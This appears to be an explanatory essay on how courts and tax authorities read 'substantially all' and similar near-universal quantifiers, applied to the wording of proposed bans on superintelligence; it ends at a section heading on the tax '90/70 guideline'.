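# How courts and agencies read "substantially all" and "essentially all", and what that implies for a ban on superintelligence

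## Why would a ban on superintelligence depend on the meaning of "essentially all"?

Many laws set conditions that require nearly all of something, but not quite all. A Delaware corporation needs a vote of its stockholders before it sells "all or substantially all" of its assets, and a manufacturer may label a product "Made in USA" without qualification only if "all or virtually all" of it comes from the United States. Tax, pension and trade statutes contain similar wording. Such phrases can be called near-universal quantifiers. Legislators use them because a plain "all" is too easy to avoid. If the Delaware rule said only "all", a company could sell every factory it owns, keep one desk, and skip the vote. But when a law uses a near-universal quantifier, a judge or an agency has to decide how far short of everything still counts.

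Since 2025, similar wording has appeared in proposals to prohibit superintelligence, roughly AI that is better than people at thinking in general. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The call itself doesn't define superintelligence. The closest thing to a definition is in an accompanying paragraph of context, which describes the AI companies' goal as systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

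The institute did not use that phrase consistently. Its announcement of the Statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Fifty-one tasks out of a hundred would count as most of them, but not as essentially all. The announcement also quotes Bengio, who expects that AI could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. The main difference between the systems Bengio expects and superintelligence as the announcement defines it is that superintelligence must outperform all humans rather than most individuals.

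None of this matters much in an open letter. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, told the institute that the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In a criminal statute, though, each version would outlaw a different set of machines. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders put forward in March 2026, already quotes the Statement's call for a prohibition.

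### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went further on September 3, 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two alternative ways. One is a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or a system that someone could easily modify to have such capabilities. The other is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

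The first of these is looser than the Statement's wording in almost every part. Under the Statement a system has to outperform people "significantly", while under the summary it only has to match them. The Statement compares the system with all humans, but Sanders and Casar refer to human performance and leave open whether they mean a typical person or the best one alive. "A broad range" describes variety rather than a share of the whole, so it is not a near-universal quantifier. A hospital can treat a broad range of diseases and still not treat most known diseases. Under the summary's wording, a system could be illegal even if it were far worse than people at many kinds of thinking, provided that the things it did well were varied enough.

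The sponsors also described their bill in other ways on the day they announced it. The press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence" and doesn't mention domains or tasks. In a post reproduced in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders wrote of "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which is a much more demanding standard than matching humans across a broad range of domains or tasks.

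Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23 and published its text. Journalists paraphrased its definition of superintelligence in three different ways. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes one that exceeds human cognitive ability, with no quantifier. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AI that exceeds human cognition "across domains". A court would give these paraphrases no weight, but they show how easily a reader swaps or drops a quantifier without noticing that the scope of the ban has changed.

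Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, which a developer can count. The permanent ban has no numerical threshold, and no comparable count exists for cognitive tasks.

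Not every case under such a law would depend on the quantifier, since the part about disempowering humanity has none. Casar also pointed reporters to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, a prosecutor might be able to bring a case without relying on the comparison with human cognition. But that comparison makes the bill a ban on superintelligence rather than on a list of dangerous abilities, and any future bill modelled on the Statement would have little else to define what it bans.

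The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses. The sponsors would then have to introduce a new bill, and they could change the definition in it.

### How judges read a statute

No court has interpreted "essentially all cognitive tasks" or "a broad range of domains or tasks" as the test for a banned AI system. The Statement is not a law, and the bill has not become one. To predict what a judge would do, we therefore have to look at how judges and agencies have read similar wording in other laws. Deciding how much that evidence counts takes a little background on how American courts interpret statutes.

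A judge starts with the text. If the statute defines a term, the judge applies that definition. Otherwise, the words have the ordinary meaning they had when the legislature passed the law, and judges often consult dictionaries of the period to find it. Dictionaries are little help with quantifiers, since they define "essentially" with phrases like "in essence" or "basically" and give no percentage. A statutory definition may not help either if it contains a quantifier. For example, the Sanders-Casar summary defines "artificial superintelligence" using the phrase "broad range", which it doesn't define.

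Courts next look at context, which can override a word's dictionary meaning. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had told his crew to throw undersized grouper overboard after an officer had found them. Prosecutors charged him under a statute against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. A majority of the Supreme Court justices concluded that the statute did not cover fish, even though a fish is plainly a tangible object in the ordinary sense. The deciding opinions relied on the neighboring words "record" and "document", the heading of the section, and the general aim of the law, which Congress had passed after the Enron accounting scandal.

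A court may read even an explicit definition more narrowly than it is written. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, causing a minor burn on the thumb. The federal statute on chemical weapons defined them broadly enough to cover almost any harmful chemical. But the Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she did chemical warfare, and partly because the justices wanted a clearer sign that Congress meant to take over the policing of local assaults. A defendant charged with building "superintelligence" would certainly cite *Bond* and argue that the judge should consider the ordinary meaning of that word when interpreting the looser phrase that defines it.

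Most judges consider a law's purpose, though they disagree about where to look for it. Some read committee reports and the sponsors' speeches in the chamber, while others think only the enacted words count. Few on either side would give much weight to a press release or a social media post, so Sanders's phrase "smarter than any human" would probably not help a developer whose system fell within the text. Lawyers can usually argue from purpose both for and against a strict reading of a phrase like "essentially all", because a reading that is too strict lets people escape the law by holding a little back, while one that is too loose leaves the word "all" with no effect.

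A court must follow higher courts' decisions on the same statute, but decisions about a different statute do not bind it. A Delaware judge's view of when a company has sold "substantially all" of its assets would therefore only be evidence for a federal judge with an AI case, though it can be strong evidence. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1947 that a word transplanted from another area of law brings its old soil with it, and courts generally presume that legislators who borrow a phrase with a settled legal meaning want that meaning. The presumption is strongest when the phrase has one settled meaning and the two laws deal with related subjects. Mergers and superintelligence are not closely related, so a lawyer relying on merger cases would have to explain why their reasoning, as well as their wording, applies to the ban.

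Congress often leaves the details of a statute to an agency. The agency can issue binding regulations within the authority Congress gave it, or guidance, which binds nobody outside the agency. Until recently, judges also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means and give weight to an agency's reading only so far as its reasoning persuades them, unless Congress has authorized the agency to define a term. If Congress expressly authorized the new department in the Sanders-Casar bill to define a "broad range" of tasks, developers would have to follow any reasonable number the department chose. Without that authority, a court could reject the number if it found the department's reasoning unpersuasive.

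### Three questions in one small example

Suppose a town bars any bookshop from selling "substantially all of its stock" to one buyer without first offering it to the public library. A shop has 1,000 books on its shelves, of which 980 are paperbacks worth $5 each and 20 are rare editions worth $1,000 each. It keeps another 600 paperbacks, also worth $5 each, in a rented storeroom. A dealer buys the 980 paperbacks on the shelves, and the library complains. What share of its stock did the shop sell?

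| What counts as the stock | Share by number of books | Share by market value |
|---|---|---|
| Books on the shelves | 98% | 20% |
| Shelves and storeroom | 61% | 18% |

Nobody disputes the facts in this example, but the answer ranges from 18% to 98%. A judge first has to settle the denominator, the whole against which to measure the part. Here, it depends on whether "stock" includes the storeroom. For the Statement's phrase, the denominator would be all cognitive tasks, and nobody has listed them. The judge then has to settle the measure, the unit in which to count. Number of items and market value give very different results in this shop because the few books that stayed behind are worth far more than the many that went.

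It only makes sense to ask how much is enough after that. The library should win at 98% and lose at 18%, but 61% is arguable. The difficulty would remain even if every book were identical and all of them were on the shelves. If the dealer had bought 850 out of 1,000, one judge might call that substantially all and another might require 900, and nothing in the ordinance would prove either of them wrong.

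A judge might also think a percentage is the wrong measure. Suppose the dealer had instead bought the 20 rare editions, which gave the shop its reputation and most of its profit. The owner would have sold only 2% of the books, but would be left with a different kind of shop. When a company sells its assets, Delaware's courts apply both a quantitative test, based on how large a share was sold, and a qualitative test, based on whether the part sold made the whole what it was.

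## How does Delaware decide whether a company has sold "substantially all" of its assets?

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines which of their decisions need a stockholder vote. Under Section 271 of the state's General Corporation Law, a board of directors may sell "all or substantially all" of the company's assets only if the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve, at a meeting with at least 20 days' notice. The board can make a smaller sale without a vote. Because the majority is of all the voting stock rather than of the votes cast, not voting has the same effect as voting no.

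The statute doesn't define "substantially all" or give a percentage. Disputes about the phrase go to the Court of Chancery, which hears corporate cases without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. The head of the Court of Chancery is called the chancellor, and its other judges are vice chancellors.

### The history of Section 271

The legislature first wrote Section 271 to loosen a stricter rule, although the section looks like a protection for stockholders. Under the judge-made law of the early twentieth century, the owner of a single share could block the sale of all or substantially all of a thriving company's property. Courts reasoned that a majority should not be able to use a company's powers to defeat the company's purpose. In the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc.*, Valihura (2022) surveyed the treatises and cases of the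 period and found looser rules for companies in trouble. A majority could sell a business that was losing money and had no prospect of recovery. In at least fifteen states, the directors of an insolvent company could sell everything without asking the stockholders.

In a healthy company, though, one investor could block a sale that everyone else wanted. The Delaware legislature ended that in 1916 or 1917 (the state's judges have given both dates) by requiring only a majority vote.

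Delaware's early statute did not mention sales of "substantially all" of a company's assets, but lawyers generally assumed that it covered them, and the legislature added the words in 1967 to make this explicit. Strine (2004), in *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc.*, relied on commentators who describe the change as a way to stop companies from evading the shareholder vote by keeping a little property "not vital to the operation of the business". That history favors a narrow reading, since the legislators were closing a loophole in a rule about selling everything, not extending the rule to every large sale. The word "vital" also suggests that size isn't the only consideration. For example, if a steel company sold its mills and kept a valuable art collection, the property it kept would not be vital to making steel.

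### The *Gimbel* test

The test Delaware judges still apply comes from a dispute over the sale of an oil business. In December 1973 the Signal Companies agreed to sell a subsidiary, Signal Oil and Gas, to Burmah Oil for more than $480 million. Signal had started in oil in 1922, but since the 1950s it had bought an aerospace manufacturer, Mack Trucks and a snack-food company, which it owned for a few years. Its directors approved the sale without a stockholder vote. Louis Gimbel, who belonged to an investment group with 12% of the stock, asked the Court of Chancery to block the sale.

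In *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* (1974), Chancellor Quillen held that a board needs stockholders' approval to sell assets if they are "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation" and the sale is out of the ordinary and "substantially affects the existence and purpose of the ...". Later judges have usually split this into a quantitative test and a qualitative test.

Quillen reasoned that a routine sale never needs a vote, but that a sale doesn't need one merely because it is "out of the ordinary." Selling an important branch of the business or carrying out a "major" restructuring isn't enough to require a vote either. Gimbel cited cases from other states that required a vote in such circumstances, but Quillen answered that Delaware's legislature had chosen different words.

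By the company's figures, Signal Oil accounted for about 26% of Signal's total assets and 41% of its net worth (assets minus debts), but only about 15% of its revenue and earnings. In the first nine months of 1973, the oil business earned a pre-tax return on assets of only 3.6%, compared with 12.8% for trucks. Gimbel's expert valued the oil properties at $761 million, far more than their book value, but Quillen found that even at that value they would be less than half of Signal's assets.

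On the qualitative side, Gimbel pointed out that oil was Signal's original business and still came first in its certificate of incorporation. Quillen focused more on the company's current business. Signal had become a conglomerate that bought and sold whole businesses as part of its ordinary work. He contrasted this with a company with a single business that sells its entire means of operating in one transaction. Stockholders have chances to object when a company changes gradually over many years, but the vote under Section 271 may be their only chance when it changes overnight.

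Gimbel therefore lost on Section 271. The court still agreed to halt the sale temporarily because the price might have been far too low, but only if he posted $25 million as security.

### *Hollinger* and the sale of the *Daily Telegraph*

Thirty years later, Hollinger International agreed to sell the Telegraph Group, which published London's *Daily Telegraph*, to the Barclay brothers for $1.2 billion. International's controlling stockholder was a Canadian company, Hollinger Inc., which owned 18% of the equity but had 68% of the votes. A stockholder vote would have given Hollinger Inc. a veto, and it asked for an injunction, arguing that the Telegraph Group was substantially all of International's assets. The case went to Strine, then a vice chancellor. International held the newspaper through a chain of subsidiaries, and Strine did not decide whether that took the sale outside the statute.

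Strine started with the statute's wording before turning to the numbers. He thought that judges had come to rely on their own gloss instead of the statute, and he opened his opinion by asking whether they had turned "substantially all" into "approximately half". He found "all" clear, and consulted several dictionaries for "substantially", which they defined as largely but not wholly the thing specified. He concluded that a "fair and succinct equivalent" of the whole phrase would be "essentially everything". On this view, the *Gimbel* test helps a judge apply the statute's words rather than replacing them.

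The dictionaries don't fully support his reading. He treated "substantially" as a synonym for both "considerably" and "essentially", but a considerable part of a company can be much less than essentially everything. He also used dictionaries from his own time rather than from 1967, when the statute was amended. The word "all" and the limited purpose of that amendment support his reading better.

Then he measured. The only other large part of International was the Chicago Group, which published the *Chicago Sun-Times* and smaller papers nearby. Bids for it had reached between $900 million and $950 million when the bidding stopped. If the two groups were the company's only assets, the Telegraph Group made up 56–57% of the total value. Strine compared them by other measures as well:

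| Measure | Telegraph Group | Chicago Group |
|---|---|---|
| Highest bids | 56–57% | 43–44% |
| Revenue, 2003 | 49.0% | 42.5% |
| Book value of assets, 2003 | 35.7% | 30.5% |
| EBITDA of the whole company, 2003 | 57.4% | 79.4% |
| EBITDA of the two groups alone, 2003 | 41.9% | 58.1% |

Strine gave EBITDA more weight than revenue or book value. EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, is a rough guide to how much cash a business generates. The shares of the company's EBITDA add up to more than 100% because its other units lost money. The Telegraph Group produced 57% of the total if those losses are subtracted, or 42% if they are left out.

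Strine's best argument was that the two groups were roughly equal in importance. If the Telegraph Group was substantially all of International, then the Chicago Group was too, and a company can't have two separate parts that are each essentially everything it owns. He also denied that either group was "vital". International was "not a human body", he wrote, and the two groups weren't its heart and liver. It could sell either one and still make money.

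Hollinger Inc. relied more on the qualitative test. It argued that the *Telegraph* was among the most respected newspapers in the world, that its owner could expect to have dinner with the Queen, and that without it International's flagship would be Chicago's second newspaper. Strine rejected this argument. He reasoned that Section 271 protects people who have invested money, so a judge should consider the economic importance of assets and not their social or aesthetic worth. He added that the price already included any economic value in the *Telegraph*'s prestige. The Barclays were paying 13.6 times the group's estimated EBITDA for 2004, although a director of Hollinger Inc. had testified that ten times was reasonable for a newspaper company. The 56–57% figure therefore included the prestige, and treating it as a separate qualitative factor would have counted it twice.

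Investors also had no reason to think that International would never sell the *Telegraph*. International didn't own the paper when it went public, and had constantly bought and sold newspapers since then. In 2000 it sold most of a Canadian newspaper group, which had produced over half of International's revenue and EBITDA, for more than $2 billion. The stockholders did not vote on that sale, and Hollinger Inc. never asked for a vote.

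Strine also doubted that the quantitative and qualitative tests are distinct. If a company can do perfectly well without some of its assets, it's hard to see how selling them could threaten its existence or purpose. And if the judge measures size by cash flow as well as book value, the result already reflects how much the assets matter to the business. In the bookshop example, the rare editions made up about 80% of the stock's market value, so a judge who counted value would hardly need a separate qualitative test. But this works only because money can measure both the size of a part and its importance.

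### How large a share has counted?

Lawyers cite a few other decisions for their percentages. In the best known, *Katz v. Bregman*, Marvel (1981) ruled that 51% of a company's assets was substantially all of them. In the most recent, *Altieri v. Alexy* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that about 38% was not. Some of the other percentages need more care because they come from contract cases.

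In *B.S.F.* (1964), a company that owned stock in two others sold one of the holdings. It argued that the holding was only 47.4% of its consolidated assets, but the Court of Chancery used actual values and arrived at 75% or more. The dispute, however, arose under an indenture, a contract that protects lenders. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on other grounds, and its chief justice wrote that the answer depended on what the parties to the contract had wanted to guard against. Quillen noted all this in 1974, but the Court of Chancery in *Altieri* still described *B.S.F.* as a sale under Section 271.

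In *Winston v. Mandor* (1997), holders of preferred stock could convert their shares into a new security if the company disposed of substantially all of its assets. The plaintiff alleged that the company had disposed of 60% of its net assets, including everything that generated income. The judge used the case law on Section 271 as a guide, but decided only that the claim was plausible enough to proceed.

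*Thorpe v. CERBCO* (1995) did involve Section 271, though the company never sold the subsidiary at issue. The court had to decide whether the controlling stockholders could have used their votes to block a sale. The subsidiary accounted for 68% of the parent's assets and was its main source of income. Without it, the parent would have had a lot of cash, a small subsidiary headed for liquidation, and one barely profitable business. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 1996 that selling the subsidiary would have been a sale of substantially all the assets.

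| Case | Share of assets | Where the rule came from | Stage of the case | Substantially all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gimbel* (1974) | 26% of total, 41% of net | Section 271 | Preliminary injunction | No |
| *Altieri* (2023) | About 38% (57–62% of revenue) | Section 271 | Motion to dismiss | No |
| *Katz* (1981) | 51% | Section 271 | Preliminary injunction | Yes |
| *Hollinger* (2004) | 56–57% | Section 271 | Preliminary injunction | No |
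| *Winston* (1997) | 60% of net | Terms of preferred stock | Motion to dismiss | Possibly |
| *Thorpe* (1995) | 68% | Section 271 | After trial | Yes |
| *B.S.F.* (1964) | At least 75% | Contract with lenders | Trial-court ruling, reversed on other grounds | Yes |

How much a decision proves depends on the stage of the case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. On a request for a preliminary injunction, the judge predicts who would probably win at trial, often in a hurry. Marvel decided *Katz* five days after the parties made their final submissions, and Strine took six days to decide *Hollinger*. Most Delaware decisions on this question are therefore either predictions or rulings on untested allegations.

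Apart from *Katz*, the answers change from no to yes at around 60%. But we shouldn't treat that as the threshold, because the cases also differed in what the company had left. Whenever a judge found that a company was selling substantially all of its assets, or might have been, those assets were also its main source of income, and there was serious doubt about what would remain. In *Gimbel*, *Hollinger* and *Altieri*, the company kept a substantial business that could support itself. Strine noticed this pattern and thought it useful to consider what a company keeps as well as what it sells. (The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state legislatures, goes further and specifies how much a company must keep to be sure of avoiding a vote.) Since the share sold and the weakness of the remainder went together, we can't tell from these cases which mattered more. No company in the table,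 for example, sold 80% of its assets and kept a thriving business worth the other 20%.

The same pattern helps reconcile "essentially everything" with a decision like *Thorpe*. A company that keeps 32% of its assets hasn't sold essentially everything in any ordinary sense, but measured by income, the parent in *Thorpe* would have kept very little. Anyone who quotes 68% as the meaning of "substantially all" should add that the share of income was much closer to 100%.

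### Why *Katz* is the outlier

Plant Industries sold several unprofitable American businesses in the second half of 1980. To raise cash, it then agreed to sell its Canadian subsidiary, which made steel drums. The subsidiary held 51% of Plant's remaining assets and brought in 44.9% of its revenue and 52.4% of its pre-tax operating income. Although each of these shares was only about half, Chancellor Marvel stopped the sale until the stockholders could vote on it.

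Marvel relied mainly on the character of the deal. Plant's historic business was making steel drums rather than trading in factories, and after the sale it planned to make plastic drums. Marvel called this a "radical departure". He also quoted the trial court in *B.S.F.*, which had called the unusual nature of a sale, rather than the amount of property sold, the critical factor. But in *Gimbel*, Quillen had already limited the reach of that passage, partly because it came from a contract case. If being unusual were enough, the words "substantially all" would have almost no effect.

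Strine described *Katz* as a striking departure from the language of the statute and as the only case in which less than 60% had been enough. He did not say that the result was wrong, and the company's profits support it better than the argument about plastic does. By Marvel's figures, the Canadian business made $5.3 million in 1980 while the American businesses lost $4.5 million. That would mean Canada earned all of Plant's profit rather than 52.4% of it, although Marvel warned that Plant's allocation of overhead and taxes might have distorted the figures. The plaintiff also alleged that the Canadian plant had been the company's only income-producing facility for four years. If so, *Katz* is closer to *Thorpe* than it appears from the 51% figure. It remains weak authority for treating half of a company as substantially all of it.

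### *Altieri* and the trouble with labels

In 2021, the cybersecurity company Mandiant sold its FireEye business for $1.2 billion. FireEye made products that detect and prevent attacks, and Mandiant kept its business of responding to attacks. FireEye had brought in 62% of the company's revenue in 2019 and 57% in 2020. Mandiant's stock fell by almost 18% after the announcement, and a stockholder, Michelle Altieri, sued because the company had not held a stockholder vote on the sale.

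Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick dismissed the case before the parties gathered evidence. She divided the sale price by Mandiant's total assets, which its public filings put at a little over $3 billion, and got about 38%. She found that this fell short of "substantially all", citing Strine's "essentially everything" in support. The defendants had divided the price by the company's stock-market value and got 23%, but McCormick did not rely on that figure, partly because the web link they cited no longer worked. Depending on the measure, the same sale could be 23%, 38%, 57% or 62% of the company.

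The 38% figure is also flawed because it compares FireEye's sale price with the book value of the whole company, which is often lower than its market value. If the defendants were right that Mandiant was worth over $5.3 billion, then 38% overstated FireEye's share, which would have helped Altieri's case, but she still lost.

The plaintiff had a stronger case on revenue. McCormick accepted that FireEye's share was close to the revenue figures in *Thorpe* and *B.S.F.*, but she thought its much lower share of assets outweighed this. The board also forecast that FireEye would shrink to 42% of revenue by 2023. Most importantly, Mandiant could earn money without FireEye, and took in about $122 million in the quarter after the sale. On the qualitative test, McCormick reasoned that Mandiant was a cybersecurity company both before and after the sale.

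Weinstein, Banks and Tannenbaum, three lawyers at the firm Fried Frank, found this last step hard to reconcile with *Katz*. They observed in *What Constitutes a Sale of "All or Substantially All" of a Company's Assets* that a judge could have seen Mandiant's sale as a radical shift from one line of business to another. Marvel could equally have said that Plant was a drum manufacturer before and after its sale. A description of a business can always be made broad enough to cover the company both before and after a sale, so the result of the qualitative test can depend on how general a description the judge chooses. Neither Section 271 nor *Gimbel* settles how general it should be.

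### When a company loses everything

A court doesn't need the *Gimbel* test when a company sells everything it owns. The only assets of ATP Marin, a Delaware corporation, were three yachts. In August 2016 its president, Hamdi Akin Ipek, transferred them to a one-day-old corporation for $100 each and a share of any future charter revenue. By then a Turkish court had put trustees in control of ATP's parent company, which owned 97% of ATP's stock. Ipek never told the trustees about the transfers.

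In *ATP Marin, Inc. v. Sentinel Global Partners USA, Inc.*, David (2026) ruled after a trial that the transfers violated Section 271 and ordered the yachts' return, nearly ten years after Ipek had signed them away. The usual time limit was three years, but David held that it did not start running until July 2020, when the trustees' side discovered what had happened. Unwinding the deal was fairly simple because the yachts were still in dry dock at a Turkish marina, where the parent had been paying for their insurance and upkeep. Recovering a working business from the company that bought it is much harder, so stockholders usually try to stop a sale before it closes.

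A transfer of all a company's assets can fall outside Section 271 if someone other than the company makes the transfer. The storage company Clutter defaulted on a $20 million loan in 2023. Its lender foreclosed on all of its operating assets and auctioned them to the only bidder, Iron Mountain, which already owned about 27% of Clutter. Two minority stockholders argued that they should have had a vote, but Fioravanti (2025) dismissed their claim in *Glean Tech Fund II LP v. McIntosh*. Section 272 lets a company pledge its assets as security without a stockholder vote. Fioravanti followed a 2006 ruling by Strine and reasoned that if the pledge needs no vote, neither does a lender's enforcement of it. Strine had worried that a vote at that point would let stockholders obstruct lenders, who would then charge companies more to borrow.

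A struggling company can't rely on this to hand its assets over voluntarily. In *Stream TV*, the directors had agreed to transfer all the company's assets to a new company that its lenders controlled, in place of a foreclosure. Valihura wrote that Section 271 contains no exception for insolvent companies. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the statute covered the deal, because Stream's charter required a vote on any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all its assets, and "disposition" plainly covered it. The legislature then amended Section 272 in 2023 to confirm that no vote is needed when a lender exercises its legal rights to sell pledged assets without the company's consent. Both *Glean Tech* and *Stream TV* involved all of the company's assets, and the dispute was about which kinds of transfer require a vote.

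### Is the test too unpredictable?

Weinstein and colleagues report that lawyers who plan such deals generally find the cases somewhat inconsistent and hard to predict. A board that isn't sure whether it needs a stockholder vote can hold one anyway, but that takes weeks, and a buyer may not wait. Burmah Oil gave Signal's directors three days to accept its offer, and kept the right to withdraw if anyone sued. A vote can also give a controlling stockholder the power to block a sale that an independent board supports, as it would have in *Hollinger*. If the board skips a vote that the law required, a court may stop the sale or undo it.

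In a 1999 case involving General Motors, the Delaware Court of Chancery acknowledged that *Gimbel* reflected a preference for doing justice in particular cases over giving deal lawyers clear guidelines. Quillen thought that the statute did not lend itself to a strict mathematical standard, and the later cases support his view. Even with a 60% threshold, the judge in *Altieri* would have had to choose between measuring by assets (38%) and by one year's revenue (62%). Specifying a single measure would remove that choice but make evasion easier. If only book value counted, for example, a company could sell a profitable business that its accounts undervalued and keep an unprofitable one that they overvalued.

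Strine took a position in between. He conceded that the cases offered "less than ideal certainty", but he blamed the judges more than the statute. He thought some had strayed from its words and others had spent too long on sales that weren't close cases, including the one in *Gimbel*. He wanted courts to read "substantially all" more literally, without replacing it with a number.

The uncertainty seems narrower than the complaint suggests. Under these decisions, a board that sells a third of the company and keeps a profitable business is unlikely to need a shareholder vote. If it sells the only part that makes money, it should expect to need one, even if that part is well short of 90% of the assets. The hard cases are sales of roughly half to two-thirds, especially when the company also changes its line of business. Weinstein and colleagues note that litigation over the phrase is relatively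 rare. That may be because most boards can tell whether they need a vote. It could also be because cautious boards hold votes they don't need or abandon sales that would have been lawful, and neither would reach a judge.

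## What percentages does tax law attach to "substantially all", and why do they differ?

Federal tax officials have attached several percentages to "substantially all", unlike Delaware's judges, who have declined to set one. Courts in tax cases have sometimes accepted shares far below any of those percentages. Most of these cases concern reorganizations, which are corporate combinations or restructurings that US law treats as tax-free if they meet certain conditions.

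A company that exchanges its property for something more valuable usually owes tax on the gain, even if it receives stock rather than cash. Congress made an exception for reorganizations because the owners haven't cashed out. Suppose two sisters trade their bakery for shares in a larger one. They still own part of a bakery, and they received no cash to pay the tax with, so the law lets them wait until they sell the shares.

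The exception covers ordinary mergers and deals in which one company exchanges its own voting stock for "substantially all of the properties" of another. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, explained this condition in *Rev. Rul. 88-48* (1988), a published ruling on how it thinks the law applies to a set of facts. It said Congress wanted to include deals that are mergers in effect and exclude deals that split a company in two, which have to meet separate conditions. Giving up nearly all of a company's assets for stock more or less amounts to a merger, unlike selling a branch that holds a tenth of them.

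If a deal fails the "substantially all" test, the shareholders of the target (the company that gives up its assets) owe tax, and the target may also owe tax on its own gain (Wellen, 1993, *New Guidance Is Needed for the 'Substantially All' Rule*).

### The early cases

In July 1927, the Arctic Ice Machine Company signed a bill of sale for all its property, but a second document immediately returned its receivables, the money its customers owed it. These made up about 32% of the company's net book value. In *Arctic Ice Machine Co. v. Commissioner* (1931), the Board of Tax Appeals, the forerunner of today's Tax Court, disregarded the transfer and return of the receivables. It found that the company had transferred only 68% of its assets and ruled that this was not substantially all of them. The Board supported that number only by citing its own earlier decisions on a different tax provision,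 in which 68% of a company's stock was not substantially all of the stock.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached a similar result in *Pillar Rock Packing Co. v. Commissioner* (1937). The owner of a fish cannery in Washington had transferred everything except $45,295 of receivables. The transferred property made up 57% of its assets at cost, or 68% at the price the buyer paid. The company argued that "properties" meant only the physical property used in the business, all of which it had transferred. The court answered that Congress would have said so if it had meant that, and gave "substantially all" its ordinary meaning.

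Appeals courts sided with the taxpayers on this question in two other cases from the same decade. In *Western Industries Co. v. Helvering* (1936), the D.C. Circuit ruled on a California alcohol manufacturer that had transferred its plant, stock of materials and goodwill for cash, notes and shares worth about $1.12 million. It kept almost $280,000 in cash and receivables, along with a ranch. By the court's figures, the company transferred about 80% of its assets, or 86% after subtracting the cash it used to pay debts. The judges readily called this substantially all of its property.

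The Third Circuit accepted 86% in *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. First Nat. Bank* (1939). A gasoline distributor had transferred its whole business to a new company but kept about $575,000 of stocks, bonds and mortgages. The 86% figure depends on the value of the distributor's goodwill, which the court took to be $2 million. Without the goodwill, the company transferred only about 72% of its assets. The Third Circuit put more weight on the fact that every asset the business needed had gone and that the company had kept "merely investments". (The IRS still won the appeal on another issue.)

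### What the company kept, and why

No single percentage fits all the rulings. These four cases are consistent with a threshold somewhere between 68% and 80%, but in 1927 the IRS ruled that a company had not disposed of substantially all its properties when it transferred about three-quarters of them. In 1936, in *Milton Smith v. Commissioner*, the Board of Tax Appeals decided that 71% was enough.

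The IRS reconciled the two in *Rev. Rul. 57-518* (1957). It wrote that the answer depends on the facts and circumstances, not on any particular percentage, and that what the company kept, why, and how much are important. The company in *Smith* had kept $52,000, mostly in cash and receivables, to pay debts of about $46,000. That would leave only about $6,000, less than 5% of its net worth. In the 1927 ruling, much of the remaining quarter seems to have been operating assets, and the company may have meant to stay in business or to sell the rest to someone else.

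The deal that prompted the 1957 ruling was easier to judge. A steel fabricator transferred all its plant and equipment and 97% of its inventory to another steel company. It kept cash, receivables, notes and the last 3% of the inventory, together worth roughly as much as its debts. It then paid the debts, gave the buyer whatever was left, and dissolved. The IRS ruled that the transfer met the "substantially all" test.

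The amount a company can hold back for its creditors is limited. The Board in *Smith* imagined a company with $1 million of assets and $900,000 of debts that transfers only $100,000. Its owners keep nothing, because the remaining $900,000 goes to the creditors. The Board still thought this would probably not count as transferring "substantially all" of the assets, since the buyer would receive only a tenth of them.

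As in the Delaware cases, a company that keeps a working business looks as if it has sold only part of itself. Tax law also distinguishes money that the owners keep from money that the company passes on to its creditors.

### The 90/70 guideline

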